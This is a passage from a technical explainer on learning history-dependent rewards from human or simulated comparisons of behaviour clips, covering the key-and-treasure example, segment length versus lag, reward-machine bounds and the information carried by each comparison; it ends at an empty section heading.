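# Segment length and shared-prefix comparisons for finding rewards that depend on distant past events

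## Rewards that depend on the past, and what a comparison measures

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number attached to each step of behaviour. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for that number. Preference-based reward learning instead asks people which of two recordings of behaviour is better. An algorithm fits a reward function, called the reward model, to their answers, and the agent trains on that. Most versions of the method assume that the reward for a step depends only on what happens at that step.

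The assumption fails in a small example from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022). An agent moves around a square room with a key near the bottom and a treasure near the top. Each step at the treasure is worth 1 if the agent picked up the key earlier, and 0 if it did not. The recorded state holds only the agent's position, so two agents can take the same action from the same spot and earn different rewards. No function of position and action gets both right. If the agent already picked up the key in half of the treasure steps in the data, the function with the lowest squared error predicts 0.5 for every treasure step, which is wrong each time.

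### Terms

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. A segment, or clip, is a run of consecutive steps from a trajectory, shown to a labeler, the person or program that judges which of two options is better. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. A history-dependent reward, usually called non-Markovian in the literature, also depends on earlier events.

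Early and colleagues write a history-dependent reward as R(s, a, h), where s is the state, a is the action and h is a hidden state that summarizes the part of the past that affects the reward. The hidden state starts at a fixed value and follows the update rule h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t)). In the key-and-treasure example, h starts at 0, switches to 1 when the agent enters the key zone and stays there. The reward is h at the treasure and 0 everywhere else. Adding h to the state makes the reward Markov. Reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards, use the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as holding just enough memory to make the reward Markov. The key-and-treasure example needs a machine with two nodes, "no key" and "key".

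The hidden state h can be a fact about the world that the recording leaves out, or something in the labeler's head, such as a mood set by earlier events. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but Early and colleagues require that h never influence what happens next in the environment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a similar-looking case that violates this requirement, in which the agent can enter a rewarding room only if it has already visited the room with the key. There, the past changes where the agent can go, whereas in the treasure example the agent can always reach the treasure and the key changes only the reward for being there. Checking which case applies matters because a reward machine that also has to track which rooms the agent can enter ends up with states it does not need.

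Suppose the agent picks up the key at step 12 and stands at the treasure from step 40 to step 49. The lag is the number of steps between an earlier event and the later reward it changes, so here it ranges from 28 for the first treasure step to 37 for the last. We split the trajectory at a step called the fork, here step 30. The prefix is the part before the fork, which includes the key pickup, and the suffix is the part after it, which includes the treasure steps. At the fork, h holds everything about the prefix that still matters for later reward.

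### What an answer measures

The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards over its steps. For two segments with partial returns G1 and G2, the usual model of a labeler gives the probability of choosing the first as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G1 − G2))).

β measures how reliably the labeler's choice follows the difference in summed reward. At β = 0 the labeler is equally likely to choose either segment, and at large β the labeler almost always chooses the one with the higher sum. This is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found it in nearly all the recent work they reviewed, though they argue that people judge by more than summed reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still calls it a standard assumption.

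In this example, the agent already has the key in both segments. The first segment contains three treasure steps and the second contains one, so G1 = 3 and G2 = 1. With β = 1, the labeler picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. With β = 0.5, the probability drops to about 0.73.

Rearranging the formula gives log(P / (1 − P)) = β(G1 − G2). Even unlimited answers to one question would therefore determine only P and β(G1 − G2). With β = 1, returns of 13 and 11 give P = 0.88, and so do returns of 3 and 1. Any reward that both options earn cancels out, as does a constant added to every step if the segments are equally long. Doubling all rewards while halving β also leaves P unchanged, so the logistic model alone cannot separate the size of the rewards from the reliability of the labeler.

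The same arithmetic determines whether answers to a question can show that reward depends on the past. Suppose the Markov hypothesis is that treasure is always worth 1, and the history-dependent hypothesis is that it is worth 1 only after the agent has fetched the key. Both predict 0.88 in the question above, because both agents have the key, so even a million answers would not settle which hypothesis is right. In a second question, the first agent spends three steps at the treasure without ever fetching the key, while the second agent fetches it and spends one step there. The Markov hypothesis still predicts 0.88 for the first option, but the history-dependent hypothesis predicts 0.27, because the returns are now 0 and 1. A modest number of answers to this question would settle which hypothesis is right.

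A set of comparisons identifies a quantity if unlimited data from those comparisons would determine it uniquely. Knox and colleagues use a similar definition: a preference model is identifiable if infinite, exhaustive preferences contain enough information to recover a reward equivalent in behaviour to the true one. The word "exhaustive" matters because a real study covers only the comparisons its designer chose. If every agent in the recordings fetches the key before it reaches the treasure, the data cannot identify the reward's dependence on the key, however large the sample. In practice, one can check for this by asking which rewards would produce the same answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first describes the class of rewards that produce the same distribution of comparisons, then addresses what a learner can still guarantee.

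### An early demonstration, with scores instead of choices

Early and colleagues tested whether a model with memory could recover rewards of this kind. Their Key task is the treasure example. In the Charger task the hidden state is a battery that gains 0.02 for each step in a charging zone, up to a maximum of 1, and each treasure step pays the current charge. Twenty-five steps of charging make every later treasure step worth 0.5, so there is no single earlier event to find. In the Timer task the treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards; the hidden state is a clock. Episodes in all three last 100 steps. (A moving treasure and a modified lunar-landing game completed the set.)

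For each of the three tasks, the team collected 5,000 trajectories of random actions. A simulated judge, a program with access to the true rule, gave each whole trajectory its exact total reward. The team then trained four models to predict that total. One model was memoryless and assigned each step a reward based on that step alone, then added up the rewards. The other three used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a small vector of numbers from step to step. The errors below are mean squared errors on held-out Key trajectories, averaged over ten training runs.

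| Model | Error in total | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each step's reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as an extra input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

After taking square roots, the memoryless model's error in the total is about 2.8 treasure steps, and the recurrent models' errors are 0.6 or 0.7. Memory is the obvious explanation for this large gap.

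The LSTM that predicts only the total predicts it best of all the models, but the right-hand column shows that its step rewards are on average about as wrong as the memoryless model's. Those rewards come from subtracting successive predicted totals, and they varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 0.008. A model can therefore predict judgments of whole trajectories very well and still put the reward on the wrong steps. Evaluating a reward model only by how well it predicts labels will not reveal this problem.

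The result also held when some labels were wrong. The team randomly swapped scores between trajectories, and on nearly every measure the best recurrent model still beat the memoryless model with clean labels until the swap rate reached at least 30%.

The experiment posed an easier problem than the one a designer of comparisons faces, partly because the judge gave numerical scores. A score of 0 for a trajectory with ten treasure steps and no key shows that those steps were worthless, whereas a choice between two trajectories shows only which total is probably larger. Every trajectory was also complete, so h always started at its known value. A clip that begins at step 40 may start with or without the key, and the clip may not show which.

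The third feature is the balance of the Key data. Early and colleagues filtered the trajectories so that a quarter never got the key, a quarter got it but missed the treasure, and half reached the treasure with the key. This balance is sensible, but producing it requires knowing the rule. They acknowledge that their labels differ from realistic ones, and leave pairwise rankings to future work.

### From scores to comparisons

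In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) applied history-dependent reward models to real human choices between segments. Their model computes each step's reward from all the steps so far in the segment, and also learns how much weight to give each step. On four maze-navigation datasets, agents trained on its rewards averaged a normalised score of 49, compared with 20 for a memoryless reward and 24 for an LSTM in the style of Early and colleagues. On robotic manipulation, the LSTM did slightly worse than the memoryless model, scoring 69 against 73.

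So memory does not automatically help. These scores also don't isolate the effect of memory, because the new model changed the weighting of steps at the same time, and the benchmarks contain no planted rule like the key. When the trained model supplies rewards to an agent, it receives only the last H steps, where H is the segment length from training, so nothing older can affect its output.

Sequence models have since become common, and *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a general shift towards them, which it attributes to human preferences often being non-Markovian. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still uses the older assumption, fitting a reward that depends only on the current state and action to comparisons between segments.

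*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human labeler with a program that ranks pairs of trajectories using a finite automaton, which encodes the order in which a task's subgoals must happen. One of its scoring rules gives points for subgoals completed in the right order and subtracts a little for the distance to the next one. With illustrative weights of 10 and 1, a trajectory that has the key and ends three squares from the chest scores 7, while one that ends one square from the key, without having picked it up, scores −1 and ranks lower. The scores are used only for ranking. A reward model learns from the rankings, and the agent trains on that model.

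One of the test tasks, Dungeon Quest, is a longer task similar to the treasure example: a key opens a chest that holds a sword, and the agent needs both the sword and a shield to defeat a dragon. Across their six environments, Alinejad and colleagues report that agents trained this way matched or beat most of the alternatives, including hand-written rewards, in reward earned per step of experience. However, the reward model receives the automaton's current state along with the environment's, so the memory is specified in advance and the comparisons are only needed to assign values to it. The experiments show that rankings can train a history-dependent reward once somebody knows what to remember, but they leave open whether rankings can be used to discover what that is.

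Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, address that harder problem. Their algorithm recovers the smallest correct automaton from noise-free comparisons of event sequences if the sample is rich enough. Among other things, for any two pasts that lead to different memory states, the sample must include a common ending that reveals the difference. In the treasure example, the sample must determine how "key, then treasure" ranks against "treasure" alone. Without such a guarantee, deciding whether any automaton of a given size fits an arbitrary sample is NP-complete.

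*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) addresses a related question about an agent's policy instead of a labeler's choices. It proves that histories of length |S|u² are sufficient, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of memory nodes allowed. For a 10-by-10 grid with two nodes, that is 400 steps, four times the length of a Key episode. This is a worst-case bound, and a particular task may need far shorter histories.

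### Three choices for the designer

The designer of a comparison study has to choose the segment length. If the key is at step 12 and the treasure is at step 40, no 20-step segment contains both.

The designer also decides how segments from the same trajectory overlap. Cutting a 100-step trajectory every 20 steps gives five 20-step segments, and each event appears in exactly one. Starting a new 20-step segment every 10 steps gives nine, and most events appear in two, in the first half of one segment and the second half of another.

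Finally, comparisons differ in what the two options have in common. The options can come from unrelated episodes, share a prefix and then diverge, or reach the same suffix from different prefixes. In the treasure example, two agents that share a prefix in which they get the key differ only in what they do next, while two agents that reach the treasure by the same final steps, one with the key and one without, differ in the value of those steps.

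## How long a segment must be to show the dependence

In a 100-step trajectory where the agent picks up the key at step 30 and spends only step 67 at the treasure, the lag d is 37. A labeler who sees just one segment can connect the two events only if the segment contains both. The shortest such segment runs from step 30 through step 67, which is 38 steps. In general, the segment length L must exceed d.

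Collecting more labels on shorter clips does not solve this problem. Some 25-step clips show the pickup, some show the treasure and many show neither. None shows both, so the labels give no information about the connection between the two.

### How often a random cut covers both events

A clip of 38 steps or more still has to fall in the right place. A clip that starts at step i ends at step i + L − 1, so it shows both events if i is at most 30 and at least 68 − L. That leaves L − 37 starts, or L − d in general, out of the T − L + 1 possible starts in a T-step trajectory. If the designer picks the start at random, the chance of covering both events is

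(L − d) / (T − L + 1).

The formula holds when both events are far enough from the ends of the trajectory that all L − d starting positions exist. For very long segments, some of them don't, so the last two rows below come from counting directly.

| Clip length L | Possible starts | Starts that cover both events | Share | Chance that two independent clips both cover them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
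| 38 | 63 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 51 | 13 | 25% | 6.5% |
| 60 | 41 | 23 | 56% | 31% |
| 70 | 31 | 30 | 97% | 94% |
| 80 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters because a comparison uses two clips. At L = 50, about 44% of pairs have at least one clip with both the pickup and the treasure, which is enough to learn something about treasure after a pickup. Only one pair in 15 has both events in both clips by chance, as some questions require.

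A random clip is less likely to cover two related events when the trajectory is longer. Kim and colleagues drew pairs of 100-step clips at random from existing recordings, 100 pairs for each medium-sized maze dataset and 1,000 for each large one. If such recordings were 1,000 steps long and each contained one key pickup and one treasure step, 37 steps apart, a clip would cover both events from 63 of 901 possible starts, or 7% of the time. Both clips in a pair would do so about 0.5% of the time, which gives roughly five useful pairs in 1,000.

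### What a model learns from clips that are too short

Suppose the clips are 25 steps long, and the agent already had the key in 70% of the treasure arrivals in the data. The labeler sees the agent arrive but cannot see whether it has the key. If a treasure step has a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and the labeler uses the average, each treasure step counts as 0.7. With β = 1, the probability that the labeler prefers a clip with one treasure step to a clip with none is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or 0.67. A Markov reward of 0.7 for every treasure step predicts the same answers. The standard error on that probability is about 0.05 with 100 answers and about 0.005 with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate of 0.7 more precise, but the true reward for each arrival is still either 1 or 0.

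An agent that trains on this reward will skip the key. Say the detour to fetch it costs 0.2:

| Route | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the treasure | 0.7 | 0 |
| Key first, then treasure | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The agent takes the direct route and earns nothing. It would do the same with a smaller penalty for the detour, because the learned reward gives the key no value and so any penalty outweighs it.

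The figure of 0.7 depends on the labeler averaging over the unseen past. A program that labels each clip by its true rewards would choose the treasure clip with probability 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.66, and the fitted value would be 0.67. At β = 5 the same calculation gives only 0.34, and the agent skips the key at all three values.

New clips from the trained agent would not correct the mistake either. The agent would never have the key when it reached the treasure, so a labeler with access to the true rewards would now rate the treasure at 0. The learned value of the treasure would fall and the agent might stop going there, but there would still be nothing to direct it to the key.

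Short clips can also contain accidental clues. If agents that fetched the key tend to approach the treasure from below, a model can learn to predict a higher reward when the approach is from below. This improves its predictions on the recorded data, but an agent trained on the model's rewards could collect the higher reward by approaching from below without the key.

### The unknown hidden state at the start of a clip

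Early and colleagues used whole trajectories, so the hidden state had a known starting value. When they used a trained model to reward an agent, they reset the model's hidden state at the start of each episode and carried it forward from step to step. A model whose hidden state is reset for each clip has no access to what happened before the clip began.

This causes errors even when L exceeds the lag. Suppose 70% of trajectories include the pickup at step 30, the other 30% never include it, and all of them reach the treasure at step 67. Of the 51 possible 50-step clips from a trajectory, 34 contain the treasure step. If the agent fetched the key, 13 of those 34 show the pickup and 21 hide it. If the agent never fetched the key, all 34 show treasure without a pickup. Among clips with treasure and no visible pickup, the share in which the agent actually has the key is

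(0.7 × 21) / (0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 34) = 0.59.

If the labeler again judges by averages, a model with memory learns that treasure is worth 1 after a visible pickup and 0.59 otherwise. The model captures the dependence but values the key at only 0.41, when its true value is 1. If the detour to the key reduces the reward by 0.2, an agent would now fetch it. If the detour reduces the reward by 0.5, the agent would skip the key, even though fetching it would still yield a net gain of 0.5. The key's estimated value rises to 0.57 with 60-step clips and 0.93 with 70-step clips. It reaches 1 at 71 steps because every clip that shows the treasure then also shows any pickup at step 30.

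The figure of 0.59 is correct as an average over clips, but it is wrong when the model scores a complete episode from step 1, because "no pickup so far" then means the agent has no key.

Showing that the agent lacks the key takes a longer clip than showing that it has the key. A 38-step clip can show that the agent has the key because it includes the pickup. To show that the agent never picked up the key, a clip must reach back to the start of the episode, which takes 67 steps here. A designer who wants to compare treasure with the key against treasure without it should plan for 67 steps, unless the labeler has another way to know that the agent has no key.

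Restarting the memory does even more damage in Early and colleagues' Timer task, where treasure is worth −1 up to step 50 and +1 after that. With 20-step clips, the model can't count past 20, so treasure steps of both values occur at the same count and the model can't tell them apart, even if it remembers the whole clip. Attaching the original step number to each frame would solve this problem, but it would not help with the key.

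### Clips with their past shown or summarised

The threshold L > d applies to clips shown without context. If the labeler also sees the earlier steps, the part they judge can be as short as one step.

One option is to play the episode from the start and ask the labeler to judge only the end. The designer then doesn't need to know which past events matter, but the clip takes longer to watch and has the other drawbacks of long clips. A caption such as "the agent has the key" is much quicker, but the designer has to know already that the key matters, and the caption won't reveal that the reward also depends on, say, whether the agent switched off a lamp.

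Even the full record sometimes leaves the hidden state uncertain. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) summarises the past as a belief state, a probability distribution over what the learner cannot observe. In the treasure example, a belief state might give a 70% chance that the agent has the key. The method learns from comparisons of complete, fixed-length trajectories, so the belief at each step can draw on the whole history up to that point. Computing beliefs requires a model of how the environment behaves, and errors in that model distort the inputs to reward learning. The paper's stability guarantees therefore compare the beliefs that the true and estimated models produce from the same history.

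Both the labeler and the reward model need the context. If the labeler reads the caption but the model receives only the clip, the labels will vary with the key, but the model's input won't include it, so the model will again average over the labels. If the model receives the full past but the labeler doesn't, the labels won't depend on the key, and the model can't learn the dependence from them.

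### Preference Transformer in training and in use

Preference Transformer, the sequence model from Kim and colleagues, restarts step numbering with each training clip and receives no hidden state from before the clip. Their LSTM baseline has the same limitation.

The clips were all 100 steps long, or three seconds of video. With a lag of 37, a clip includes the key pickup only if the treasure step falls at position 38 or later, which is 63 of the 100 positions. At the other 37, the clip leaves out the pickup, so the model has no information about whether the agent holds the key.

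In use, the model receives the most recent 100 steps, so once an episode has run that long, the window covers any lag up to 99. This is more context than most steps had in training, but events still drop out as the window moves. If an agent picks up the key at step 30 and stays at the treasure from step 67 to step 200, the pickup is in the window only until step 129. From step 130, the reward can fall to whatever the model learned for treasure without a visible pickup, although the agent still has the key.

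The agent's memory also matters. Kim and colleagues mainly trained agents that choose actions from the current state alone. Even with a perfect reward model, such an agent could not have determined whether it still needed the key. When they gave agents the previous predicted reward as a simple form of memory, average scores with Preference Transformer fell from 49 to 38 on the mazes and from 84 to 77 on the locomotion tasks. They suspect the scores fell because the training algorithm was tuned for memoryless agents. Early and colleagues gave the agent the reward model's hidden state as an extra input, and found that agents without any hidden state did poorly even with the true reward.

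Kim and colleagues gave a better demonstration of what clips can teach when they used 300 human comparisons to train the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a double backflip in each jump. The reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed, and an agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick. The relevant history lies within a single jump, so it plausibly fits in a three-second clip.

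The standard benchmark scores are weaker evidence for memory than they first appeared. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reran Preference Transformer and the Markov reward model on the same human preferences for four locomotion datasets. Preference Transformer's average score fell from 84 in the original results to 81, while the Markov reward model's rose from 62 to 78. Gao and colleagues note that choices such as how to normalise the rewards can have a significant effect, so most of the original gap may have had little to do with history.

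Their own method bases the reward for a step on the next k steps instead of past ones, stopping at the end of the clip. It averaged 90 on the same four datasets. To credit a key pickup for treasure 37 steps later, it would need k of at least 37 and a clip that contains both events, so the same threshold applies. The method then averages over likely futures to get a reward that depends only on the current state and action. That could reward the pickup itself, but a treasure step would still be worth the same with or without the key, and an agent might collect the pickup reward repeatedly by standing in the key zone. Performance generally improved as k increased up to a point, then fluctuated and declined.

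### A bound from the number of memory states

Often the designer suspects that the past matters but does not know which events are involved, so there is no lag to measure. An assumption about the size of the memory can take its place. Suppose a reward machine with at most n nodes produces the rewards, and that it responds to events such as "picks up key" or "reaches treasure". To work out what an event does at a particular node, a sequence has to:

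- reach the node, which takes at most n − 1 events, because a shortest route never visits a node twice;
- include the event itself, which adds one;
- reveal which node the machine is in afterwards, which takes at most n − 1 more.

The total is 2n − 1 events. For the key-and-treasure machine, n = 2, so the bound is three events. In the sequence "key, treasure, treasure", the third event is necessary because it tests whether the first visit to the treasure uses up the key.

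The n − 1 in the last step comes from a procedure that *Minimization of Automata* (2010) attributes to Moore. It starts with all the nodes in one group and splits them according to the rewards that one event can produce, then two events, and so on, stopping when an extra event splits nothing. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, and there can be at most n groups, so n − 1 rounds are enough. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives n − 2 for automata that only accept or reject a sequence. These need one fewer round because the accept or reject label already divides the nodes into two groups.

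The same total comes from comparing two candidate machines. Two n-node machines can be treated as one machine with 2n nodes, and if they differ, it takes at most 2n − 1 events to tell their starting nodes apart. For accept/reject automata with m and n nodes, *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) gives a bound of m + n − 2 and calls it optimal, so no shorter length is enough in the worst case.

The bound in frames is the bound in events multiplied by the typical number of frames between events. With n = 4 and 20 frames between events, the bound is 7 × 20, or about 140 frames. That is a little over four seconds at the playback speed of Kim and colleagues' clips.

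The bound assumes that the sequence begins at the machine's known starting node. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) meets this condition by asking for preferences between whole sequences, which its algorithm arranges by beginning and ending. Random clips do not meet it, and they again have the coverage problem. If seven events are spaced 20 frames apart, the first and last are 120 frames apart, so only 20 of the 261 possible 140-frame clips in a 400-frame trajectory would contain all seven.

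### When the bound is no use

The 2n − 1 bound requires that events can happen in any order. In many environments they can't, for example because the agent has to pass through one room to reach another. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for this case. If two reward machines disagree on any sequence that the environment allows, they disagree on one no longer than the product of the number of environment states, the number of nodes in the first machine and the number of nodes in the second. The proof shortens longer sequences by removing loops. Whenever the environment and both machines return to a combination of states they were in before, the steps in between can be removed. The shorter sequence is still possible in the environment, and the machines still disagree at the end of it.

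For a grid of 16 cells and two four-node machines, the bound is 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 steps, which is far too long for a clip and usually far more than necessary. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, have the same bound for a task in which an agent patrols four rooms in order, but they recovered the correct machine, apart from the names of its nodes, from histories of 6 steps. In a nine-cell version with a hallway between the rooms, they used 9 steps, against a bound of 144, because the hallway lengthens the shortest route to a given node.

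These experiments infer the machine from an agent's policy, and some ambiguities in such data do not depend on length. In one block-stacking task, histories of 8 steps left more than 1,000 candidate machines. The agent earns 1 per step forever after success and 0 per step forever after a certain mistake. Nothing it does after either outcome changes the reward, so it acts at random in both cases and its behaviour looks the same. A labeler's choice between the two outcomes would distinguish them.

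The bound is useless for a different reason when the memory can take many values. The clock in the Timer task needs 51 nodes and every step counts as an event, so the bound is 101 steps, but the episode lasts only 100. Yet a 51-step segment from the start of the episode is enough to show the treasure changing from a penalty to a reward.

The conversion to frames can also be inaccurate. If events are usually 20 frames apart but sometimes 60, a sequence of seven could take 420 frames. The value of n is also a guess, so a designer who assumes four nodes and plans for 140 frames may miss a dependence that needs five nodes and 180 frames.

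When there are too many histories to extend them all to the full bound, it may be better to extend only a few. In their later work on active inference, Shehab and colleagues note that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length, so covering them all soon becomes infeasible. Their algorithm starts with the machines that fit the short histories, then looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of those machines send to the same node and the other half send to different nodes. Each query about such a pair can eliminate about half of the remaining machines.

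## What longer segments cost

A 50-step clip can show both a key pickup and a treasure step 37 steps later, but a 25-step clip is too short to include both. The longer clip also shows 48 other steps, and the labeler's answer does not indicate which of the 50 mattered. Longer clips also take longer to watch, so a labeler with a fixed amount of time answers fewer questions.

### One answer, many explanations

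A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. (An "about equal" option raises the limit to 1.6 bits.) If a noisy labeler picks the better clip with probability 0.88, an answer carries at most 0.47 bits about which clip is better. At a probability of 0.73, the limit falls to 0.16 bits.

Suppose an unknown step in a clip changes the reward for some later step. A clip of L steps has L(L − 1)/2 possible pairs of an earlier and a later step, which is 45 pairs for 10 steps and 1,225 for 50. With a Markov reward, the candidates would be single steps, so there would be only 10 or 50.

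Comparisons of recorded clips rarely split the remaining candidates in half. If they always did, and the labeler never made a mistake, 6 answers would single out one pair from 45, and 11 would single out one from 1,225. But if the labeler prefers a 50-step clip with a pickup and a treasure step to a clip with neither, the reason could be any of the 1,225 pairs in the preferred clip, or something bad in the other clip.

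Longer clips also reduce the number of answers. A comparison uses two clips, so a labeler who can watch N steps in total can answer N/2L questions. With N = 10,000:

| Clip length L | Pairs of steps in a clip | Comparisons | Bits available per pair, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 500 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 250 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 0.01 |

The last column equals N / (L²(L − 1)), so it falls roughly with the cube of the clip length.

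This count exaggerates the difficulty when the model can pool answers across clips. If the recordings contain five kinds of event, there are only 25 ordered pairs of kinds, however long the clips are, and "key, then treasure" is one hypothesis wherever it occurs. But long clips create a different problem, because they tend to contain many kinds of event. If nearly every 50-step clip with a key pickup also shows the agent switching off a lamp, the designer cannot use the answers to distinguish "key, then treasure" from "lamp, then treasure", and needs clips in which one happens without the other.

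In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare whole trajectories, the longest possible segments. One of their tasks, controlling a simulated diabetes patient's insulin, runs for 5,760 steps, which makes 16.6 million pairs of steps. They acknowledge that whole trajectories make credit assignment harder and suspect that this caused the noise in their results. They used whole trajectories anyway because their labels came from a program that compares summed rewards, and such labels match human judgments poorly on short segments.

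Their method also reduces the number of explanations. A person first writes an approximate reward function, and the comparisons only have to correct it. When the function ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, training favours lowering the reward for steps in the rejected trajectory over raising it for steps in the preferred one. On a set of benchmarks where the initial function leads to bad behaviour, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the correction depends only on the current transition, so it could not express the effect of the key.

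### Large totals hide small effects

Even when the relevant event has already been identified, the other steps in a long clip can make its effect harder to detect. Take two clips with equal partial returns and a labeler with β = 1. Adding one rewarded treasure step to the first clip raises the probability that the labeler prefers it from 0.50 to 0.73. If the other steps already give the first clip a partial return 4 higher than the second's, the same treasure step raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993, and detecting the change takes more than 20 times as many answers.

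The information in an answer about a small change in reward is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first clip. If the returns differ by x and β = 1, then

1 / (P(1 − P)) = exp(x) + exp(−x) + 2.

The right-hand side is 4 when the clips are equal and about 57 when they differ by 4. Since each step can add to the difference, the worst case grows exponentially with clip length.

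Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, found the same growth in a related problem. They divide each episode into m segments, and the learner receives feedback only at the end of each one. In the binary version, the feedback is a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on the segment's total reward. They measure performance by how much reward the learner loses, relative to the best policy, while it is learning. Their upper and lower bounds on this loss both depend on exp(H·r_max / 2m), where H is the episode length and r_max is the largest reward for one step.

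For an episode of 100 steps with rewards of at most 0.1, the factor is:

| Segments per episode m | Steps per segment | Largest segment total | exp(H·r_max / 2m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 148 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. Using five segments instead of one reduces the factor by 145, while using ten instead of five reduces it by only about 1.

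Du and colleagues found that dividing the episode more finely makes little difference when the learner receives each segment's exact total instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Learning therefore suffers much more from reducing the sum to one bit than from adding up the rewards over many steps. This helps explain how Early and colleagues could learn from the exact scores of 100-step trajectories, and why a designer should not expect the same from 100-step comparisons.

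*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to larger problems, in which the learner describes states and actions by a list of features. Its bound for binary feedback contains the expression exp(x) + exp(−x) + 2 from above, where x is the largest possible segment total, H·r_max/m, so the bound still grows exponentially with segment length. Having to learn how the environment behaves adds only a polynomial term.

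These models differ from comparison studies in two ways that matter. First, dividing a recording more finely produces more labels from the same number of steps, which matches a study with a fixed viewing budget but not one with a fixed number of labels. Second, the outcomes depend on the total for one segment, whereas a labeler's choice depends on the difference between two segments' totals. Two long clips with similar totals avoid the worst case, but the totals of clips drawn at random will often differ by a lot.

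### A bound with a best length

A designer may want clips longer than the lag requires. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives a reason that applies even when the reward is Markov. The SP3O algorithm trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without a reward model. It assumes that the labeler adds up the rewards in a clip, plus a guess about how well the agent will do afterwards. In a navigation task, for example, a labeler may prefer a clip that ends with the agent approaching the goal to one that ends with it moving away. The guess can be wrong, and it matters more in a short clip because more of the future lies outside the clip.

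Their bound applies to the error in the estimated value of the current policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the segment length, and N is the total number of steps in the clips for one policy update, which gives N/2L pairs.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).
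- δ is the probability that the bound fails, and log is the natural logarithm.
- ν is the largest error the labeler can make in guessing the value of what follows the clip.

The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent numbers from a range of width W is within W·√(log(2/δ) / 2n) of the true mean. Here W = 1/(1 − γ) and n = N/2L, so the bound grows in proportion to √L, because longer clips leave fewer samples to average. The second term is the labeler's error about the future, discounted because it applies only at the end of the clip.

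Take γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05. Then 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and log(2/δ) = 3.69.

| L | Pairs at N = 1,000 | Error from guessing the future | Bound at N = 1,000 | Bound at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 3.28 | 4.64 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.94 | 3.86 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.68 | 3.39 | 1.53 |
| 35 | 14 | 0.14 | 3.73 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.03 | 4.32 | 1.39 |

The bound is lowest at L = 21 for N = 1,000 and at L = 34 for N = 10,000, so a tenfold increase in viewing justifies only 13 more steps per clip. The error from guessing shrinks by 10% with every extra step, so a few steps are enough to rebalance it with the smaller sampling error.

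The bound is more useful for seeing the trend than for choosing a segment length. The policy's value lies between 0 and 10 in this example, so an error of 3.39 is about a third of the range. The best length also depends heavily on ν, which a designer is unlikely to know. At N = 1,000, the best length is about 29 steps if ν = 10 and one step if ν = 1.

The bound also leaves out noise in the labeler's answers, because it averages the labeler's perceived value of each clip as if that value were known. In practice, the algorithm approximates this by collecting many votes on each pair and converting the share of votes into a difference in value. Assmus and colleagues used 50 simulated votes per pair.

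### The error that the bound omits

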